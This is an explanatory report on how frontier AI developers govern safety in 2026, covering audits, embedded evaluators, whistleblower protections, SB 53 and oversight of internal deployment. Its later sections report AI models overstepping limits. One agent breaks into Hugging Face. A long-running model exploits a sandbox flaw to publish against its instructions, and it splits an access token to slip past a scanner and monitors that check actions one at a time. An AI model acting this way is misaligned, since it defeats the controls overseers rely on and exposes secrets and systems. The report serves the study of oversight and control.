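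| Did the promised safeguards exist on launch day? | Access lists, monitoring logs and incident reports | Ordinary customers could use capabilities meant for trusted testers |

The auditors would need to interview people as well as read documents, because the forms can be complete even if the meeting was rushed and nobody felt able to object. They would also check whether the framework had stopped or changed a decision in earlier releases. Finding no such case could mean that OpenAI's models were safe enough, or that its staff had learned to fill in the paperwork without letting it affect the launch.

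If a serious attack was missing from the group's papers, the auditors would rate how much the omission mattered and recommend a remedy, perhaps that hostile testers send their reports straight to the group. The audit report would name a manager responsible for the remedy and set a deadline. The auditors would later check that the manager had carried it out.

This kind of audit can show that a company followed its procedure, but not that the procedure was good enough. An auditor could confirm that the right people considered whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The auditor could also tell the board that this standard is too vague for anyone to check their conclusion.

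### OpenAI moves its safety teams

In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), drawing on a *Wired* report, says chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that safety work had become harder than ever to coordinate because OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them faster. He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

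That is a good reason if the safety teams are risk owners. A safety researcher who joins a project early can change how colleagues train the model, but one who joins shortly before launch can do little except object. The move also makes these teams less suitable as a risk function. They now depend on a research executive for resources and promotion, so they may find it harder to tell the board that research is going too fast. OpenAI could have both early involvement and independent oversight if it kept a strong risk function and internal auditors outside the research organisation.

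The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI dissolved its central preparedness team that same month and moved the team's senior members to existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

The two accounts may differ mainly about what counts as a team, since the specialists could have kept their duties without all being in one unit. Compliance depends more on whether one person is still responsible for applying the Preparedness Framework consistently in all three areas. On OpenAI's account, that would presumably be Jain, whose manager under the July plan was also responsible for research.

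### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares developers from outside. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence until 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent all nine companies a survey, which five completed. Seven independent experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they wished. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

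The institute concluded that published safety frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and clear authority over decisions. It recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and establish an independent audit, and that Meta create a way to audit its framework. It credited Anthropic for committing to third-party audits. At xAI, it found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, so an auditor would have no rule to test the decision against.

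Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades are weak evidence about internal audit because three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing. The evidence also predates OpenAI's reorganisation. An index based on publications and company surveys favours companies that disclose more, so a company could score badly because it kept an excellent audit team secret, or might score well for publishing good rules if nobody had noticed that it ignored them.

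### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside a company can examine more than what the company publishes. Until September 2026, outside assessments were mostly narrower. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. These assessments did not check whether OpenAI followed its framework.

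Evaluators worked under very different conditions within a single year. For a review published in March, Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. In May, METR (2026) publicly disagreed with Anthropic about another report, on the risks of automated AI research. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

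In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, promised that embedded evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

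Anthropic's first appointment was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

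METR's own arrangement with Anthropic is much closer to what Amodei promised. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received in October company laptops, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly criticise those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide.

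This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, since bank examiners don't need the bank's invitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He expects six people to spend most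 of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents and still leave some important things unread.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
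| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

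OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them blame their dismissal on their contacts with evaluators.

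These projects may reveal important things about OpenAI's models, but as thezvi points out, none checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second Transluce assessment in early 2027, which would come closer because it would cover how test results influence release decisions.

### What insiders and outsiders can each see

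An internal auditor with full access can examine material that even METR can't see at Anthropic, including legal advice and the design of the models. The auditor can also investigate a problem in any department without negotiating a new agreement, and check months later whether a fix has lasted. Schuett notes that external audits usually describe a company at one moment and may lack important context.

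Outsiders who work with several developers can see when one company's normal practice is unusually weak. They are also more likely to question assumptions that everyone inside the company shares, and their careers don't depend on its executives. They can sometimes tell the public what they find, whereas an internal auditor normally reports only to management and the board. Even then, the public may learn much less than the evaluators did, as with METR's redacted November report on Anthropic.

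METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring shows why a company needs both external and internal checks. The reviewers found weaknesses but did not verify OpenAI's fixes. An internal auditor could have tested the fixes within days and told the board if they didn't work.

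## Can employees stop or expose a dangerous decision?

Auditors and evaluators usually learn about a problem from the researchers and engineers who were there when it started. These employees can also object inside the company, tell outsiders what they know, or stop working, alone or together. A frontier developer has to take them seriously because few people have their skills and hardly anyone else sees how a model behaves before its release. But most of them own shares in the company, have signed confidentiality agreements, and can be fired at short notice.

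### Objecting inside the company

Objecting internally carries the least risk for the employee and can work quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after employees saw failures that its tests had missed.

That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and executives may have had a warning. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Sam Altman a letter about this. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), the letter cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that in a replay of the incident, its new monitors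 had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours before it happened. If both accounts are right, the two employees had identified the relevant gap in monitoring, and acting on their warning might have prevented the break-in.

The employees could not make anyone act, because an objector has only as much influence as managers allow. Even Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, ran into this. The team studied how to control AI more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that when Leike resigned in May 2024, he complained that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other groups.

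Employees who have lost confidence in an executive need a safe way to reach someone above that person. OpenAI's staff apparently lacked one during the inquiry into Altman's dismissal. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that the inquiry gave them no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

### Acting together

The greatest show of employee power at a frontier developer came in November 2023, when about 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman.

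The employees used that power against a board that was trying to hold the chief executive to account. As TIME points out, they had valuable equity to protect. The board had also barely explained itself. Either way, employees' power helps safety only when most of them want to use it for that purpose.

Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Leopold Aschenbrenner, all known for their concern about safety, appear not to have signed. All four had left by mid-May 2024. OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information, which he disputes, and the other three resigned. Resigning in protest may draw attention to a problem, but it also leaves fewer people inside who would object to the next one. The field doesn't necessarily lose their skills, though, as Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks.

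Staff have since organised across companies. In 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter urging both companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use. The Pentagon had just penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A joint letter makes sense because one company's staff can achieve little if a rival takes the contract. Even so, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down.

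"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, drew more support. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The total later passed 1,300. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who signed, guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers.

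The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They worried in particular about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They didn't ask any company to slow down at the time, though some later press reports described the letter as a call for a slowdown. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories and reported that they didn't want a pause, only the option of one.

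The companies had little reason to resist the letter, since Dario Amodei signed it, as did several of his co-founders at Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In a supportive statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace its development, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace" development so that society has time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

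Employees backed the 2023 letter with a credible threat to leave, but "Pacing the Frontier" included no threat and addressed its demand to a government. It showed that concern about the speed of AI research extended well beyond the safety teams, and probably made it easier for company leaders to endorse pacing in September. It is not evidence that employees can stop a training run their managers want to continue.

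### Telling outsiders

Until 2024, OpenAI made it expensive for former employees to criticise the company. That May, *Vox* reported that departing staff could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to disparage OpenAI. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo gave up his equity rather than accept such a restriction. After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released most former employees from the terms.

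In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
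- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, but the hotline lacked the requested route to people outside the company.

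Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how far one person's warning can spread. Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people who build AI believe in earnest that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within two days.

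Coxon was a credible witness partly because he gave up his Anthropic equity. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of it would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the industry. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) describes how two Anthropic employees then publicly supported parts of his account and kept working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were the most concerned.

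Coxon warned about what people in the industry believe and the pressure they work under. He did not expose a particular decision, so a regulator or a court would have had little to investigate. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that a race would eventually force companies to skip steps in their oversight.

Amodei published his essay on pacing five days after Coxon resigned, and Altman soon agreed with him. Coxon doesn't deserve sole credit for this, because he had himself been alarmed by METR's August report on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR could write that report because OpenAI had let it examine company records and had assigned staff to help. One of them was Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, whom OpenAI dismissed about five weeks after the report came out.

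### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all publicly criticised the company or the industry. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Researchers read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI's staff had used it to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. During the summer, Balesni was trying to persuade OpenAI and its rivals to avoid designs that would let models do more of their reasoning where researchers couldn't read it.

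A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, republished by the *Hindustan Times* as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what happened. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in several employees, including these three, and asked to see their personal phones. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. Greenblatt had also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry under contract to METR. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate, simultaneous meetings.

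The two sides disagree about nearly everything that matters.

| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and there was a further "significant breach of trust" | They put safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests |
| Korbak's contact with outsiders | Signal was not an approved channel, though this was not the only reason | OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR, which was his job |
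| Balesni's contact with Greenblatt | No detailed public explanation | He had permission, and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave this as the reason; she had asked IT to remove the access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| The leak to The Information | Investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect, according to Balesni | All three deny leaking, as does Greenblatt |

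OpenAI has not described the further breach of trust. In a statement quoted by Financial Express, it said that it generally keeps employment matters private and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was given his reason verbally, without details of what he had said or when. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders can't establish whether any secret left the company, what the rules allowed at the time, or whether OpenAI would have treated a less critical employee more gently. Both explanations could also be partly true, since the researchers might have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone else.

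On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to go ahead with embedded evaluators, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, and set clear rules for how employees may work with those groups. OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with the recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi welcomes this but gives it little weight, because he thinks OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. He considers clear rules on outside contacts an important early test.

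The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from outside oversight. It has not done so, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. They also feared that their former colleagues would be deterred from speaking up, and there is some evidence for this. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because employees who don't know which act was the offence can't be sure of avoiding it. Anthropic gave its employees a clearer rule in October, when it gave METR access to its offices. It told them to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as the design of its models.

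In a letter, Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. OpenAI has no legal duty to answer such a letter.

### What California's SB 53 protects

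California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, addresses the main complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter by letting some employees report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives this right to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one.

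The report must concern either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The employee doesn't have to prove the information but must have reasonable cause to believe it.

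LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 works alongside an older California law that lets any employee report legal violations to the authorities. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an engineer who sees managers ignore one can report it, even if the engineer has no safety duties.

| Who reports what, and to whom | Protected? |
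|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells California's attorney general that a model could help terrorists kill thousands | Yes, with reasonable cause |
| A sales employee tells the attorney general that the company broke its safety framework | Yes, under the older law |
| A safety researcher tells a manager about a lawful practice that might kill 20 people | Probably not |
| A contractor who tests models reports any of these | Generally not |
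| A safety researcher gives the same information to METR or a newspaper | Not by SB 53 |

Legislators deliberately excluded contractors; an analysis by the California State Assembly lists their removal among the amendments to the bill. The exclusion matters because developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. The act also doesn't cover staff employed under another country's law, such as many of Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

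Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who use it get monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses them. The board can therefore learn of concerns even if the chief executive doesn't want to share them. But a quarterly schedule is slow for a company that released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model.

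An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the burden of proof favours the employee, who has to show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to do so. If the employee wins, the judge can make the company pay their legal fees. A lawsuit is a more serious threat to the company than the state's own penalty for retaliation, which is only $10,000 per violation. LawAI considers that far too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

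SB 53 would do little to protect Korbak's and Balesni's contacts with METR and Greenblatt, because neither recipient is on its list of people and bodies to whom protected reports can be made. Balesni may be better protected for his internal work, because he discussed his monitoring proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and the law can cover reports to people with authority over the employee. He would still have to show that he was describing a specific and substantial danger or a violation, which is difficult when the concern is about a type of model that companies might build. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in would probably have had a stronger claim if OpenAI had punished them and its published framework had promised that monitoring.

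Even a successful report may not stop a dangerous decision. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken the law. SB 53 makes it safer for some employees to expose a danger, but the company still makes the decision about the model.

### Does this power shrink as AI does more of the research?

A walkout hurts a company in proportion to the work that nobody else can do. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the research, and staff and AI could each do the other's work. If 95% of the staff leave, the company loses 0.95 × (1 − *a*) of its research. That loss is 95% with no AI, but only 19% if AI does 80% of the work, which a determined chief executive could probably endure.

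Employees could keep their leverage if people and AI do different jobs. If every result needs a person's approval, losing 95% of the approvers could still delay nearly everything, however much the AI produces. The remaining employees might have more power than before, because each would be responsible for more of the output. But the company could end its dependence on them by dropping the approval step, which would also remove a safety check.

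Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was already writing the large majority of the code the company merged. Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that staff have lost most of their bargaining power. But a strike by researchers would no longer threaten the research once AI reaches the "superhuman AI researcher" stage in Lifland and colleagues' forecast, when a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the world's best human team. If they are right that this will probably happen in 2027, a threat like the one employees made in 2023 may work for about another year.

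Employees could keep the power to expose a dangerous decision longer than the power to stop one, because exposing it takes only one person with access to the evidence. An automated company might have fewer such people, though, and could choose them for their loyalty. Those employees would also depend more on the records the models leave. If developers adopt designs that hide more of a model's reasoning, an employee may suspect that something is wrong but have no evidence to show a regulator. Balesni's campaign over model design therefore affects what future whistleblowers can prove.

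If transformative AI is ten or more years away, courts will have time to decide who counts as a covered employee, and legislators could extend protection to contractors and outside evaluators. Staff might also develop professional norms about when to refuse work, as engineers and doctors have. But more people will have learned to train frontier models, so individual employees will be easier to replace.

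On a short timeline, a retaliation suit could easily end too late to affect the decision that prompted it. Companies can act sooner by writing down which outsiders their employees may talk to and about what, and by giving staff a direct line to the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI or the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. Employees could also agree now, while their companies still need them, on which test results or broken promises would make them stop work as a group.

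## What can company governance do if AI research is automated within a few years?

Developers wrote most of their safety rules with product launches in mind. Once AI does much of the research, a company makes its most important decisions earlier, when it chooses which new model may help build the next one and what that model may access. It can use a model this way for months before selling it, or never sell it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the public had never used the models behind the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October.

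Harm from such models may be hard to notice. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that a model that writes the code for experiments could alter figures, bury inconvenient results or lead researchers towards dead ends. It might do this because it has aims of its own, or because it is trying too hard to finish a task and treats oversight as an obstacle. Nobody knows the answer to a research question beforehand, so a false result can look like an ordinary disappointing one. If the model also helps to train its successor, the successor may inherit the fault. A safety review just before release would come too late to prevent any of this.

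The law requires little at this stage. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and to report on that risk to a state office about every three months, but it sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. According to Transformer, a single adviser at the office reviews the reports.

### How much of the research does AI do?

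The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 measure different things. Transformer reports the two coding figures, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers the staff polls, and The Indian Express quotes the benchmark result.

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes | Over 80% | Writing code is only part of research |
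| Share of OpenAI's computing power used for writing internal AI code | Up a hundredfold in six months | It measures effort, not results, and the starting share was at most 1% |
| Anthropic employees' estimates of how much faster they work with the best internal model | Up to 12 times | The company collected them in informal Slack polls |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | It covers tasks with clear answers |

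The benchmark index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the growth figure. It treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. For example, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only about twice as fast.

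Whether a doubling of research speed leads to self-sustaining acceleration depends on how large a further gain each gain produces. Suppose AI's help adds 100% to the speed of research, the better models that result add a further gain *r* times as large, and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 100%, 50%, 25% and so on, and research levels off at three times its original speed. If *r* is 1.1, each gain is larger than the one before and research keeps accelerating. METR's figures concern the first gain, and one year of data provides very little evidence about *r*.

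Some evidence suggests that a self-sustaining process has not begun. Anthropic's researchers told METR that their work advances mainly with AI assisting them rather than working alone. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

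The doubling is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

However, METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

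### Who decides that a company has crossed the line?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. The risk report Anthropic published in August put the speed-up below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the published report with the private version, which METR had read. The private version's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

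In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A document about Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold.

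When progress is fast, it is sensible for a company to base decisions on the models it expects to have, because if it waits for proof, it may already be using the dangerous model when the proof arrives. This also leaves a lot to the judgement of a company that loses time and money if it answers yes. The public learned how close the August estimate had been only because METR had seen the private version.

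### What can change between two board meetings?

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, which is close to the recent trend. If the best model can handle an eight-hour task when a company's directors meet, the best model at their next quarterly meeting could handle a task of more than 13 hours. After a year, the length could reach 64 hours, or eight working days, and after two years 512 hours, about three months of full-time work.

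| Process | Time | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra to its release | 27 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| A rapid internal audit | 8 weeks | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| The gap between quarterly board meetings | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| A yearly audit cycle | 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
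| Drafting, passing and bringing in a law | 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

The trend could slow down or speed up, and by the second year, projections based on the two doubling times already differ by a factor of six. Task length also doesn't measure risk, which depends on what systems a model can access, what it is trying to do and whether anyone is monitoring it. Risk can jump while task length stays the same, for example when an engineer gives an existing model access to a new system.

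A board that waits for its regular meeting will often learn about a model weeks after staff start using it. Outside reviewers face the same delay. METR's review of the July models appeared almost four months after the date it covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more. Directors could partly address this in advance by requiring notice before any model enters internal use, naming someone who may stop a run without asking them, and specifying which test results call for an emergency meeting.

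### Rules for training and internal use

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) was an early attempt to say what rules for internal deployment should contain. It warned that a misaligned model could work undetected in a company's research, and that a company could gain enormous power out of public view. It recommended that developers extend their safety frameworks to internal use, including tests for models that covertly pursue their own aims. It also called for a written policy on who may use an internal model and for what, a technical team to monitor that use, and an oversight board above the team. Finally, it recommended that developers share some information with selected outsiders and plan for emergencies with governments.

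**The long-running model.** A year later, OpenAI ran an internal test of a model it had built to work on hard problems for very long periods. The task was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the task's public instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the public instructions. Instead of giving up as earlier models had, it spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already copied the method.

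In another test, a security scanner detected an access token, a kind of digital pass, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when needed, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked actions one at a time.

OpenAI paused access until it had trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions and built a monitor that tracks entire sessions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed command would have tried to kill every process the model was allowed to kill, but it timed out before it ran.

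This was a fairly good use of limited deployment, since staff found the faults while few people had access. One weakness is that the user decides whether the model may continue after an alert, and a researcher waiting for a result is not impartial. Another is that the public did not learn of the GitHub incident until at least ten weeks after it happened, by Transformer's count, although OpenAI had celebrated the same model's mathematics in the meantime.

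**Safety cases for training.** The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many details of the safety-case guidelines that OpenAI published in September. Under the guidelines, developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests, track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which work cannot continue. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. Developers should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not internal deployment, where employees can connect a model to far more of the company's systems than during training.

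Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November, helps enforce one of these rules. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that any job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, the models stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that OpenAI keeps checking for models started outside the system.

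A researcher in a hurry would therefore have to get around a technical barrier to skip the paperwork. But Control Room can only confirm that somebody approved the safety case. The quality of the case depends on who wrote it, who reviewed it and whether they felt free to refuse.

**Reviews between stages.** The staged reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November fill part of the gap left by the September guidelines. If AI research is being automated, the review before internal deployment matters more than the one before release, because it is the last chance for people to examine a model before it starts to influence their code, their experiments and perhaps its own successor. Apollo's oversight board would be most useful at this review, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have to see every internal deployment decision.

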